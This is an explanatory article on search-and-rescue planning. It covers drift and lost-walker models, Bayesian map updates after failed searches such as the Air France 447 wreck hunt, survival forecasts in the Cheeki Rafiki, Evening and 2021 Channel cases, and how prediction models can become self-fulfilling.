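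The Philippine Coast Guard has also adopted SAROPS, according to GMA News' *PCG gets advanced SAR planning system for maritime safety, disaster response*. Metron, which developed the program's mapping and planning components, credits it in *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman* with leading the U.S. Coast Guard to a fisherman who had spent almost 12 hours in the water. This is a developer's account of one success, so it can't show how often people are found in the areas the program marks as likely.

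The Coast Guard has been preparing to move to a web version, SAROPS 3.0, because version 2.5 depends on mapping software that is becoming obsolete, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024). The notice says the new version will have a clearer interface, simpler steps and faster performance, but mentions no change to the drift model. In May 2025, crews could still use only version 2.5 in real searches, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025). The Coast Guard then expected version 3.0 to be fully operational by the end of that September.

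### The Glasgow walkers

On land, a lost person can choose where to go. Ewers and colleagues simulate that choice with software walkers, each of which keeps a single goal for the whole run: water, trees, buildings or paths. The researchers based the frequency of each goal on a British study of where searchers had found 130 solo hikers.

Each walker starts near the last-seen point, with a random error of about 100 metres, and moves across a grid of five-metre squares. What it does next depends on its goal:

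- A walker heading for water follows the direction in which water would run downhill. The larger a stream or lake is, the more likely the walker is to go around it.
- A walker heading for buildings or trees surveys the land visible from a height of 1.6 metres. It moves in the average direction of the visible squares that best match its goal.
- A walker heading for paths is drawn to nearby routes, with a pull equal to the route's score divided by its distance. A major road scores 10 and a footpath 2, so a footpath 100 metres away pulls twice as hard as a major road a kilometre away. Once on a path, the walker chooses at random at each junction and rarely turns back.

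The model doesn't simulate fatigue, and most of its walkers go on for 10 km. The researchers estimate where each one would have stopped by drawing times from records of how long lost people kept moving and converting them to distances at 3.87 km per hour. A time of one hour therefore marks a possible find 3.87 km along a walker's route. The researchers don't adjust these times for the weather on the day.

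For the test, the team took about 300 last-seen points recorded by mountain rescuers on the Isle of Arran. They turned these into a smooth map with a machine-learning method and drew 270 starting points from it. The simulated walkers made 50,000 routes from those starting points, and the team sampled 41 million possible find locations along the routes. They then compared the kinds of land where the simulated finds fell with the kinds of land in the British study.

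About 38 percent of the simulated finds were on open ground, compared with 41 percent in the study. This is the most persuasive result, because no simulated walker was heading for open ground. Roads and paths accounted for 39 percent, compared with 32 percent in the study. The results for buildings and trees were still far from the study's figures. On an overall measure of mismatch, where lower is better, the model scored 61.56 and a random map scored 159.16. The team's 2023 version did worse than random, at 306.02.

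The test has two weaknesses. The British study supplied both the frequency of each goal and most of the results the team hoped to match, so some agreement was built in. The team also compared types of land rather than specific locations, so a map could put the right share of people on paths and still put them all on the wrong path. To test whether the model predicts locations, researchers would have to run it on individual past cases and check how much probability it gave to the place where each person was.

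The model also places people too early along their routes, by about 1.2 km at its walking speed. Some walkers stopped early, so the sampled finds came after an average of 0.75 hours of walking, compared with 1.06 hours in the historical curve.

The University of Glasgow says the model needs more development and validation before real-world use. Ewers originally planned to predict locations with machine learning, but search teams had not recorded enough detail to train a model. In his thesis, Ewers reports that the drone-flight planner he added outperformed one standard search algorithm by more than 250 percent. That figure measures how well a drone uses the map, not how accurate the map is.

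Other recent research combines location forecasts with drones. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) uses profiles of lost people to choose an initial search strategy, which the drones revise when they find a clue such as a footprint. Angelis and Boukas (2026), in *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident*, present a drift model small enough to run on the drone itself. They report finding the person more than 80 percent of the time, even when the drone starts searching 20 minutes after the fall. A survival forecast matters less over such a short time than over a search of several days.

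A more speculative approach uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on whether these models can distinguish missing people's routes that ended near a notable terrain feature from those that ended in aimless wandering. The experiment also tests whether prompting a model to consider such features improves its estimate of where the person is.

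### Forecasting a place and spotting a person

Before Nicola Ivaldo's body was recovered in July 2025, rescuers used mobile phone data to narrow the search to 183 hectares on the north face of Monviso, according to The News International's *A red pixel in the snow*. They sent drones into a gully that was too dangerous for people to search. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026) credits AI with identifying where he was, but the search area came from the phone data rather than a location forecast.

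The software only examined the photographs. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* describes it as a system for recognising colours and shapes. According to Newser's *AI Helps Rapidly Crack Yearlong Mystery in Alps*, it flagged the missing climber's helmet on the afternoon after the flights, whereas people might have needed weeks or months to check every image.

In search planning terms, the phone data changed the probability of area, and the drones and software raised the probability of detection. The difference matters most when a search finds nothing. If the software had flagged no helmet, the rescuers would have needed to know how often it misses one before deciding whether to look elsewhere.

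### Updating the map after a failed search

A failed search is evidence that the person is somewhere else. The evidence is stronger when the search had a higher probability of detection. Suppose the probability that the person is in area A is 0.5, in area B 0.3, and in the rest of the map 0.2. A team searches A with a detection probability of 0.8 and finds nothing.

There was a 0.2 chance of missing the person in A, so A keeps 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other areas keep their 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers now add up to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 makes the total 1 again:

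A: 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17

B: 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.50

Rest: 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities after new evidence. The person is now three times as likely to be in B as in A, so the next team should search B if the searching conditions are similar.

But perhaps the team searched A in fog, and the real detection probability was only 0.3. A then keeps 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the total is 0.85:

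A: 0.35 ÷ 0.85 = 0.41

B: 0.30 ÷ 0.85 = 0.35

A is still the better place to look. A coordinator who believes the figure of 0.8 will leave A too soon and won't be able to see the mistake from the calculation.

For every particle, SAROPS estimates the chance of detection on each straight leg of a search from how close the aircraft or boat came to the particle. It treats the legs as independent, so if two legs each had a 0.5 chance of detecting a person, it calculates the chance that both missed as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is too low if both legs would miss for the same reason, such as the crew looking for an orange life jacket when the person isn't wearing one.

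### The search for Air France 447

Investigators faced this problem after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The later searches were for wreckage and flight recorders, so survival played no part in them, but the update works the same way.

The wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Two ships listened for the two flight recorders' underwater beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. A sonar search in August 2009 covered an area the ships had not, and also failed. Oceanographers then traced the drift of bodies and debris backwards and recommended searching a rectangle they considered 95 percent likely to contain the wreck. In 2010, sonar teams searched the rectangle and the areas to its south and west but did not find the wreck.

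The French investigators then asked Stone and colleagues for a new probability map. The team gave a weight of 35 percent to an even spread over the whole circle, 35 percent to a pattern from nine earlier crashes, which favoured the area near the last known position, and 30 percent to the drift of the bodies, traced back in time. They then reduced the probability of each place according to the searches that had failed there.

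For the beacon search, the analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, and the chance that any one beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. They also allowed for the possibility that the same impact had destroyed both beacons. This gave a detection probability of 0.77, so a location within range of one ship's path kept only 23 percent of its weight before the rescaling.

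Both beacons had probably failed. Investigators later recovered one, and it produced no signal even when connected to a fully charged battery. The ships had thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay, but their real chance of hearing a beacon there was close to zero, not the 0.77 used in the calculation.

The team had doubts about the beacons, so it also drew a map that assumed both were silent. On that map, the wreck was in an area of high probability. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week.

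Stone and colleagues' numbers imply a 16 percent chance, before the search, that both beacons were dead, and a 23 percent chance that a ship passing within range of the wreck would hear nothing. If the ship did pass within range and heard nothing, the chance that both beacons were dead rises to 0.16 ÷ 0.23, or about 70 percent. The team multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range, so a point within range of two paths would keep about 5 percent of its weight. But a dead beacon is silent on both passes, and if the calculation reflects this by treating the beacons' condition as a single unknown, the point keeps about 17 percent. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the beacons' condition and the wreck's location together.

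They also argue that the failure to use Bayes' rule in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. This is plausible, since the earlier plan had relied mainly on uncertain currents. But three of the four authors worked for Metron, which sells this kind of analysis. The benefit of a Bayesian map in 2010 would also have depended on its makers' estimate of detection. If they had trusted the beacons, the map would have lowered the probability of the right area.

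### Adding the chance of survival

To compare the chances of a live find, the coordinator also multiplies by the survival forecast for the hour of arrival, as in the invented case of the hill walker. Take A and B before any search, with a detection probability of 0.8 in both. A is exposed and takes a long time to reach, so the survival forecast there is 0.2. In B, which is sheltered and close, it is 0.8:

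A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08

B: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.19

When survival is counted, B is more than twice as good as A. A planner that ignores survival, like the one in SAROPS, would choose A, because the chance of finding the person alive or dead is 0.40 there and 0.24 in B. Ignoring survival leads to the same choice as assuming it is equal everywhere.

Location and survival can also depend on each other. Suppose a missing sailor is equally likely to be in a raft or in the water, and tomorrow's survival forecast is 0.9 for the raft and 0.2 for the water. The overall forecast is 0.55. An aircraft then searches the whole area, with a 0.9 chance of spotting a raft and a 0.3 chance of spotting a swimmer, and its crew see neither. The chance that he is in a raft falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the overall forecast falls to 0.29. If the crew's real chance of spotting a raft was lower than 0.9, the new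 forecast is too pessimistic.

Now suppose that the forecast of 0.2 for area A was wrong and the real chance of survival there is 0.7:

A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28

A is now better than B, and the order changes at any survival chance above 0.48. The location map and the detection estimate were right, but the team went to the wrong place because of the survival forecast. A has to wait unless the coordinator has kept another team in reserve.

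A mistake about clothing alone could cause such an error. Suppose a boat needs ten hours to reach the average man in the Army model's example, who is in rough water at 7 °C. The model predicts that he will be dead when the boat arrives if he is wearing a swimsuit, but alive if he is wearing the warmest dry suit. A coordinator who doesn't know about the suit would send the boat somewhere else.

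## When is a search called off, and what part does the forecast play?

A service suspends a search when it no longer expects to find anyone alive. It may conclude this from a survival forecast, from the area crews have already covered, or from a belief that someone else has made the rescue. American coordinators have often kept searching well past the forecast time of death. In the English Channel in 2021, a mistake that didn't involve a forecast ended a search while people were still alive.

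### The Coast Guard's rules

The U.S. Coast Guard keeps its search rules in the Coast Guard Addendum, which supplements the national and international manuals. The last full edition was published in 2022 (U.S. Coast Guard, 2022). The message announcing the interim manual of February 2026 does not give a survival percentage or hour at which a search must stop.

Turner and colleagues describe the test for suspending a search as it stood in 2009. The search coordinator could stop the search when further effort appeared futile. Crews could resume if new evidence indicated that the person had been outside the searched area or that earlier information was wrong.

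The Addendum also recommended a checklist. Its main questions were:

- Did crews search the correct place for the correct object?
- Was the starting position certain?
- Could the person have survived the accident, and the time since?

Only the last question needs a survival forecast. The others concern the location map and the search itself, and a coordinator who gets them wrong can call off the search for someone who is still alive, even with a perfect forecast.

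Time also counts against a search for reasons unrelated to the missing person's body. Drift spreads the possible positions over a larger area, while aircraft and crews become harder to find. Suppose that on the second day of an invented search the area is 4,000 square miles, that aircraft can cover half of it, and that they have a 0.6 chance of detecting a person in the part they cover. If every part of the area is equally likely, the chance of finding the person is:

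0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

By the fifth day the area has grown to 40,000 square miles, and the same aircraft can cover a twentieth of it:

0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

The Coast Guard calls this figure the probability of success, and it counts finding a body as a success. If the survival forecast has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1 over the same period, the chance of finding the person alive drops from 0.24 to 0.003. The larger search area reduces that chance tenfold, and the lower forecast reduces it eightfold. A coordinator could therefore have good reason to stop even if the forecast were much higher.

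### What coordinators said in 2008

The best evidence on how coordinators use these forecasts is now 18 years old. In May 2008, Turner's team interviewed staff at six command centres and the Coast Guard's search school, after sending them a questionnaire. In August the team telephoned seven centres, most of them the same ones, and in September it showed 13 duty officers a draft design for a new survival tool.

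Staff distrusted the heat-loss model CESM, and the margins they added to its predictions could greatly lengthen a search. Suppose a man falls overboard at six on a Monday evening and the model predicts that he will survive for 14 hours, until eight on Tuesday morning. Doubling the prediction, the largest margin that staff described, extends the search to ten on Tuesday night. Because staff regarded sunset as the natural time to suspend a search, they would then continue until dusk on Wednesday, 47 hours after the fall and more than three times the prediction.

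The staff had reasons to distrust the model. Besides its 36-hour limit, it could not handle several possible situations at once, such as one victim in a raft and another in the water. Its weather figures often came from offshore buoys, where conditions could differ from those around the victim. Instructors often cut short the training on the model, so many users had little chance to learn when it was likely to be right.

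Some of this behaviour was still under-reliance. The clearest example is that staff said they did not use functional time in planning. The best time to have aircraft overhead is in the hours before the predicted collapse, when a person can still signal. Staff who ignored functional time lost information about when to search hardest, and searching for extra hours at the end could not make up for that. The physiologists' doubts about the 34 °C threshold justified treating functional time as uncertain, but the estimate could still have helped.

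The margins on survival time are harder to judge. In the accidents that Xu and colleagues used to check the Army's model, the predicted survival times for people who died were mostly too long. If CESM's predictions were also too long, doubling them kept crews searching for people who were already dead. But two men in wetsuits had survived longer than even the ceiling that Turner's team proposed. To settle the matter, the Coast Guard would need to count how many people its crews found alive after the predicted survival time, and Turner and colleagues report no such count.

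Press and political attention also lengthened searches. Staff said that searches generally continued until media interest had faded, and ran for another day if the family had enlisted a prominent politician. They did this to show that they were making every possible effort. The pressure was more common in warm-water districts, where victims may survive for days and where the model gave coordinators no usable figure to cite when a senator asked them to keep searching.

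The forecast was also used to explain a suspension to relatives. The duty officers wanted a display simple enough for families to follow, so that they would have fewer reservations about the decision. The officers didn't want past survival cases on the screen, because relatives might misread them. The Coast Guard's search office, which sponsored the project, ruled out a percentage scale on the survival graph, and Turner's team proposed the words "good", "fair", "poor" and "unlikely/deceased" instead.

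Describing the chance of survival in words avoids the false precision of an uncalibrated percentage. It also makes the decision to call off a search harder to question, because a family cannot tell whether "poor" means 20 percent or 2 percent.

### Cheeki Rafiki, 2014

The 12-metre British yacht *Cheeki Rafiki* capsized on 16 May 2014, about 720 miles east-south-east of Nova Scotia, while sailing from Antigua to Southampton with four men on board. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the loss of the yacht Cheeki Rafiki* (2015) concludes that the keel had come off.

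The skipper's personal locator beacon, a pocket-sized emergency transmitter, sent its first alert at 04:05 (times are in UTC). The Coast Guard's rescue centre in Boston took charge of the search, and its first long-range aircraft arrived at 11:00. Aircraft and merchant ships searched until 09:40 on 18 May, 53 hours and 35 minutes after the alert.

News reports gave a single survival time of about 20 hours. The Christian Science Monitor's *British yacht missing* attributes it to Coast Guard officials, and Soundings adds that the estimate assumed the best emergency equipment the yacht might have carried. The official investigation found two separate forecasts, for average men in two different situations:

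| Assumed situation | Functional time | Survival time | Search's chance of finding the person or raft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water to the neck, in foul-weather gear and life jackets | 12.3 hours | 15.5 hours | 6% |
| In a life raft, in water to the waist | 14 hours | 21 hours | 82% if the raft was upright, 92% if capsized |

The public figure of 20 hours was close to the forecast for the raft. The search lasted about two and a half times as long as the raft forecast and almost three and a half times as long as the forecast for men in the water. These margins are even larger than those coordinators described in 2008.

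The Marine Accident Investigation Branch accepted the reasons for stopping the search. Crews would very probably have seen a raft, and they had seen none, so any men who had escaped from the yacht must have been in the water. By then they would have been in the water far longer than anyone expected them to survive.

The argument about the raft is sound as far as it goes. Suppose the chances of raft and water were equal at the start, and use the lower figure of 82 percent for the raft. After the failed search, the weights are:

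Raft: 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09

Water: 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47

The chance that the men were in a raft falls from 50 to 16 percent (0.09 ÷ 0.56). But the search had only a 6 percent chance of finding a man in the water, so crews would nearly always have missed him whether he was alive or dead. If the men were in the water, the case for stopping depended almost entirely on the survival forecast.

Several other estimates supported it. The international search manual gives 25 hours as a realistic upper limit for a normally clothed person in water at 15 °C, and the sea was about 16 °C. The manual recommends searching for 18 hours at that temperature, or up to 60 if the person may have a life jacket or raft and conditions are not adverse. Conditions were adverse, with winds of 30 to 50 knots and waves of around four metres. The upper limit that Turner's team had proposed comes to 28.5 hours. Rob Hewitt survived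 far longer than that at the same sea temperature, but he was wearing a full wetsuit.

The investigators' report also defines survival time as ending at a core temperature of 28 °C, which indicates that the Boston centre was not using the 25 °C that Turner's team had recommended five years earlier. But even another 14 hours, close to the largest difference in that team's test, would have raised the raft forecast to only 35 hours, and the search lasted much longer than that.

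One piece of evidence, the signals from the mate's beacon, raises a doubt about the forecast for men in the water. The beacon began transmitting at 06:29, sent its last position at 22:48 and sent its last signal at 02:36 the next morning. To work properly, it had to be above the water with its aerial upright. If he was still holding it at 22:48, he was able to function more than six hours after the forecast time of collapse and was alive about three hours after the forecast time of death. The signals don't prove this, because the beacon had a buoyancy pouch and a lanyard and may have kept transmitting without him.

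A cautious coordinator could have counted the 15.5-hour forecast again from the mate's last beacon signal. The search continued for 31 hours after that signal, twice the forecast, so the decision to stop is still defensible even if he was alive then.

The distance was a harder problem, as the functional time shows. The first aircraft arrived almost seven hours after the alert, and extending the search on the third day could not have made up for that delay. A man in the water was forecast to collapse less than five and a half hours after the aircraft arrived. After that, the crew of a fixed-wing aircraft would have had to spot someone in rough seas who could no longer signal. They also needed to see a survivor before dropping equipment, or it might land out of reach.

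### Why the search resumed

On 17 May the container ship *Maersk Kure* found an upturned hull, but the weather was too rough to launch a boat and inspect it. So when the search ended the next morning, nobody knew whether the life raft was still on board.

The decision caused an outcry in Britain. Soundings reports that more than 239,000 people signed a petition to resume the search, and that well-known sailors joined the appeal. Robin Knox-Johnston, the first person to sail alone and non-stop around the world, urged people to listen to the Coast Guard but asked whether one more check might be worthwhile. On 20 May, after a formal request from the British government, the search resumed. Under its own test, the Coast Guard needed new evidence to resume a search, and the investigators mention none. The public appeal and the government's request were the kind of outside pressure that command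 centre staff had described six years earlier.

On 23 May a helicopter from an American warship found the hull. A swimmer identified it as *Cheeki Rafiki* and saw the raft stowed in its usual place. He also found the cabin flooded and got no response when he knocked on the hull, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The search ended for good early the next morning with no trace of the men.

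Like the extensions that staff had described in 2008, the second search saved no lives. But it did settle the question of the raft, and a photograph of the hull helped investigators work out how the keel had failed. These findings help the families and other sailors, but a service should count such benefits separately from the chance of a rescue, because they may not justify the same risk to crews.

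Richard Dein, a retired Coast Guard search specialist, told Soundings at the time that the service should not have stopped searching after two days, because the men were experienced and had a raft on board. He also said that too little was known to blame anyone. However, the men had never used the raft, which was still on board.

Dein's caution came from a case in Guam in the mid-1970s. He had ended a five-day search for three fishermen in a small boat, and ten days later a Navy destroyer picked them up alive. They told him several search aircraft had flown over them. From then on, he searched until he saw no reasonable expectation of survival, and then for one more day. A fixed extra day is a crude rule, and it wouldn't have saved those fishermen. But it makes sense as an allowance for errors a coordinator can't see, such as a crew flying over a boat without noticing it.

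### The Evening, 2023

The fishing boat *Evening* left Washington State's Olympic Peninsula on 12 October 2023 and was due back on the 15th. According to The Maritime Executive's *Survivor From Lost Fishing Boat Saved After Coast Guard Ended Search* (2023), the Coast Guard learned the boat was missing when a crew member's daughter called, and announced a search on 24 October. Aircrews covered more than 14,000 square miles in eight hours. The Coast Guard called off the search the next day and sent its condolences to the family.

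A passing vessel found one of the crew on 26 October, alive in a life raft off Vancouver Island. His crewmate was still missing.

There is no evidence that a survival forecast ended this search. The Maritime Executive does not give a predicted survival time or report whether planners had assumed that the men might have a raft. The crews could equally have looked in the wrong place or flown past him.

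A forecast would have been hard to make in any case, because nobody on shore knew when the boat had got into trouble. At an air temperature of 12 °C, the dehydration formula that Xu and colleagues use for life rafts predicts a loss of about 1.9 percent of body weight a day, which reaches the fatal 20 percent after a little over ten days. If the men had entered the raft on 12 October, their predicted survival time would have run out on the 22nd, before the search began. If they had entered it on the 15th, the time would have run out on the 25th, the day the search ended. If the boat had sunk on the 20th, their predicted survival time would have lasted until the end of the month.

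These dates are an illustration, not a reconstruction of the Coast Guard's reasoning. They leave out death from cold, and any drinking water in the raft would have made them later. They show how much a forecast can depend on its starting time. A coordinator who enters the earliest possible time of the accident gets the forecast that runs out soonest, and may end the search while the person still has days to live. When deciding whether to stop, it is safer to assume the latest plausible time.

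In the same week, the Coast Guard searched off Georgia for the *Carol Anne*, another fishing boat that had vanished without a distress call, with three men on board. The search covered about 94,000 square miles over seven days and found nothing. The difference in length between the two searches fits the longer searches that warm-water centres had reported in 2008. Two cases can't establish the reason, though, and the *Carol Anne* at least had a known fishing area, about 80 miles offshore.

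Soundings' *if the coasties quit looking*, a column meant to reassure families, claims that the Coast Guard never suspends a search too early and uses PSDA to make sure. The rescue off Vancouver Island and the case of the fishermen from Guam contradict the first claim. PSDA can't ensure that, either. It can estimate how long a man in a raft may live, but it can't determine whether he has a raft or whether an aircrew has missed it.

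### The English Channel, 2021

On the night of 23 to 24 November 2021, an inflatable boat carrying at least 33 people from France towards England was swamped in the Channel. Two people survived. Searchers recovered 27 bodies, and at least four people are still missing. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), which the British government set up to examine the disaster, concluded that the loss of life was avoidable.

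Britain's HM Coastguard called the boat "incident Charlie". The coordinator at Dover took the boat's first call at 01:48 and thought it might be a real emergency. At 02:27 he broadcast a Mayday relay, which requires ships in the area to help. A French warship about 15 minutes away did not respond. The *Valiant*, a British border service cutter, reached the position at about 03:24.

The *Valiant* and a helicopter found three other small boats that night, and the *Valiant* took their occupants on board. None of the three matched what the coastguard knew about Charlie, but the Dover coordinator concluded that the second was Charlie. He did not write this down or tell his colleagues, and the records named a different boat. The *Valiant* stopped searching at 06:46. The day shift believed the incident was over and later closed it.

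The coordinator was exhausted, having worked a 12-hour shift without a break, alongside two trainees. A more senior officer should have reviewed his decisions but did not. Many in the coastguard also believed that callers from small boats exaggerated their distress. When the calls from Charlie stopped and no sinking boat turned up, this belief made it easier to suppose that the boat had been sound all along. The coordinator did not seriously consider the other explanation, that the callers were in the water.

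The failed search was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. Later drift calculations indicate that the helicopter probably flew over the area containing the swamped boat. But the coastguard had not told the crew to look for people in the water, and had done no formal search planning. The crew flew tracks 0.7 nautical miles apart, which is suitable for finding small boats, but the international manual recommends closer spacing for a person in the water. By the standard of the American checklist, they were searching for the wrong object. In that night's poor visibility, the crew would probably have had to fly directly over someone to see them.

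Professor Michael Tipton, the inquiry's survival expert, gave evidence that a few people may have drowned at once from cold shock, but that most were probably still alive when the *Valiant* arrived. Some died before sunrise at around seven. Others lived into the morning, and a smaller number were still alive in the early afternoon. Most drowned when they could no longer hold on to what was left of the boat, because their limbs had become too cold to use, they had lost consciousness or their hearts had stopped. He thought it unlikely that any of the missing had survived more than four to five hours after entering the water.

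Tipton made these estimates without seeing any French post-mortem findings. But they agree with the account of one of the survivors, Issa Mohamed Omar, who told the inquiry he remembered about ten people being alive in the morning.

HM Coastguard did nothing to find them between 06:46 and 12:57, when it learned that a fishing vessel had discovered bodies in French waters. Daylight and visibility were good enough for a search, and the helicopter located bodies without difficulty that afternoon. The Cranston Inquiry found that an adequate search during the day would have saved more lives.

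### The forecast as a reason to continue

According to the Cranston Inquiry, if not for the mistaken belief, the search would have continued until the upper limit of survival that HM Coastguard had calculated, which means at least throughout 24 November. The executive summary does not give the limit in hours. A search that long would have covered the whole period in which Tipton believed people were still alive.

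In this case, following the forecast would have been safer than following the judgement of the person in charge. A survival limit gives a coordinator a reason to continue searching when calls have stopped, crews have found nothing and everyone is tired. It could do the same when staff doubt a caller's honesty, since their doubts don't affect the water temperature used to estimate the limit.

This works only if the upper limit allows for the hardiest person in the group and for those who stay partly out of the water. Tipton thought the missing could have endured four or five hours at most. If HM Coastguard had stopped searching after that long, it could have abandoned the people who were still alive in the afternoon. The inquiry has asked HM Coastguard to examine whether its cold-water model is the most suitable.

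A forecast also cannot protect people whose case has been closed by mistake. HM Coastguard had a survival limit, but it had no effect because staff believed the people were already safe. To prevent such an error, coordinators would have to keep searching until the limit expired unless someone had confirmed that the people on the rescued boat were the ones who had called. That night, checking the second boat against the information about Charlie would have revealed the mismatch while most of the callers were probably still alive.

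## Can a survival forecast make itself come true?

A survival forecast can make itself come true if a rescue service searches less because the forecast is low. The missing person then has a smaller chance of rescue, and if they die, the forecast looks correct in the records. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in search and rescue. The best evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts comes from hospitals, where doctors predict how patients in a coma will fare after cardiac arrest and often withdraw life support when the outlook is poor.

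### How survivors disappear from the records

In this invented example, 1,000 people are still missing after 24 hours, and 60 of them are alive. If the searches continued, crews would rescue 20 of the 60, and the other 40 would die before anyone reached them. But the service's model predicts that nobody lives past hour 24, so the service ends every search then, and all 60 die.

If the service had kept searching, it would have found 20 people alive and learned that the model was wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, for an accuracy of 98 percent. Because the service stopped, those 20 people died, and the model appears to have been right in every case.

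The forecast did not cause the other 40 deaths, but because of it, no one knows how long those people lived. If a developer refits the model to these records and counts everyone still missing at hour 24 as dead, the new model will also predict no survivors after that hour. It may even predict lower survival than the old one before hour 24, because a smooth curve that has to reach zero at hour 24 will be low at hour 20 too. A service that stops searching below 5 percent might then stop at hour 20.

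Part of the mistake is treating "not found" as "dead". Statisticians call a survival time censored when they know only that it was longer or shorter than some value. If rescuers dig someone out of an avalanche alive after 10 minutes, that person could have survived for at least 10 minutes, and if they dig someone out dead after 40, that person died at some point during those 40 minutes. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* describes an earlier analysis of 422 burials that allowed for both kinds of uncertainty. It put the chance of survival at 92 percent for the first 15 minutes, 30 percent at 35 minutes and 2.6 percent beyond 130 minutes. The analysis could not have produced the last figure if every team had stopped digging at 35 minutes, because the method depends on data from people whom rescuers reached late.

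This problem affects statistics on when searchers found people more than it affects the Coast Guard's heat-loss model, which its developers did not fit to search records. *Persons with dementia missing in the community*, which used newspaper reports, reports that searchers found 90 percent of survivors within two days. That figure reflects how long and how hard others looked, as well as how long people live.

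### When a harmful model looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those the model expects to live longest, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted.

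The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors treat either everyone or no one before the model is introduced. The model then divides patients into two groups by a single feature, and doctors treat only the group with the higher survival forecast. The mix of patients stays the same, and in each group some live and some die.

Accuracy is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who died, with ties counting as half. If the treatment never lowers survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall once doctors use the model. If doctors previously treated everyone, and the treatment helped the group that now loses it, using the model also does harm. Both results hold however well the model performed on past data.

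The same thing can happen with searches. Suppose a service has always searched at length for everyone, and rescues 250 of 500 people in sheltered places and 50 of 500 in exposed ones. A model correctly forecasts survival rates of 50 percent and 10 percent for the two groups. The service then begins ending searches early when the forecast is below 20 percent, and rescues from exposed places fall from 50 to 20. The model's AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.79, although 30 more people have died.

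A model can also score worse because its forecasts helped save people. If the service had instead responded to the low forecast by sending extra help to exposed places, and had rescued 150 people there, the AUC would have fallen to 0.60. A manager who checked only the AUC would scrap this system in favor of the first.

Checking calibration helps more, because it reveals that the model forecast 10 percent survival in exposed places, where only 4 percent of people survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, any change it made to treatment had no effect on outcomes. A loss of calibration is therefore a useful warning, but it makes the model look simply too optimistic. If a developer refits the model to forecast 4 percent, the service will keep ending the same searches early, and the new forecasts will be well calibrated,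 so a calibration check will no longer reveal the problem.

The philosophers King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions turn into feedback loops when nobody has to account for them, and so nobody corrects them. Correction is even harder with search records, because some missing people are never found. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a real rescue service, because its proof assumes that doctors know whether each patient lived, and because searches varied in length before any model existed.

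### Coma after cardiac arrest

When doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient may stay unconscious because the brain went without oxygen. Doctors then check reflexes, brain waves, scans and blood for signs of severe brain damage. If they predict a poor recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that if the prediction was wrong, nobody can learn from the error.

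South Korea is a useful comparison because doctors there rarely withdraw treatment. In *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, a registry of 1,373 Korean patients included only 12 withdrawals. Of 660 patients who were still unconscious after at least three days, 108 (16 percent) later had a good outcome. If doctors had treated three days of coma as hopeless and withdrawn life support from all 660, the registry would have shown no good outcomes among them, and the prediction would have appeared correct for every patient.

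European guidelines are more careful than that, telling doctors to wait at least 72 hours and look for two or more unfavourable signs. To test whether withdrawing treatment under such conditions still prevents some recoveries, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment after 72 hours. They matched as many as they could with similar patients in Korea and Italy who had stayed on treatment. They counted an outcome as good if the patient could manage basic daily activities independently six months later.

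| Patients compared | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more unfavourable signs, Korean match | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more unfavourable signs, Italian match | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of signs, Korean match | at most 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number of signs, Italian match | none or 1 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

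Where the signs were clear, withdrawing treatment prevented no good recoveries. But 194 of the 497 patients did not have two unfavourable signs on record, so their outlook was unclear. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18 percent of these patients, or about 35 people, might have recovered well if treatment had continued.

That estimate depends on the matching. The doctors may have seen something that the records left out, in which case their patients were sicker than the matched ones. Among all eligible patients, not just those whose treatment had ended, about 31 or 32 percent recovered well whether or not the hospitals allowed treatment to be withdrawn. This seems to count against a large effect. But 35 more recoveries among the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials would have raised the rate by only about one percentage point, too small a change for this comparison to detect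 reliably.

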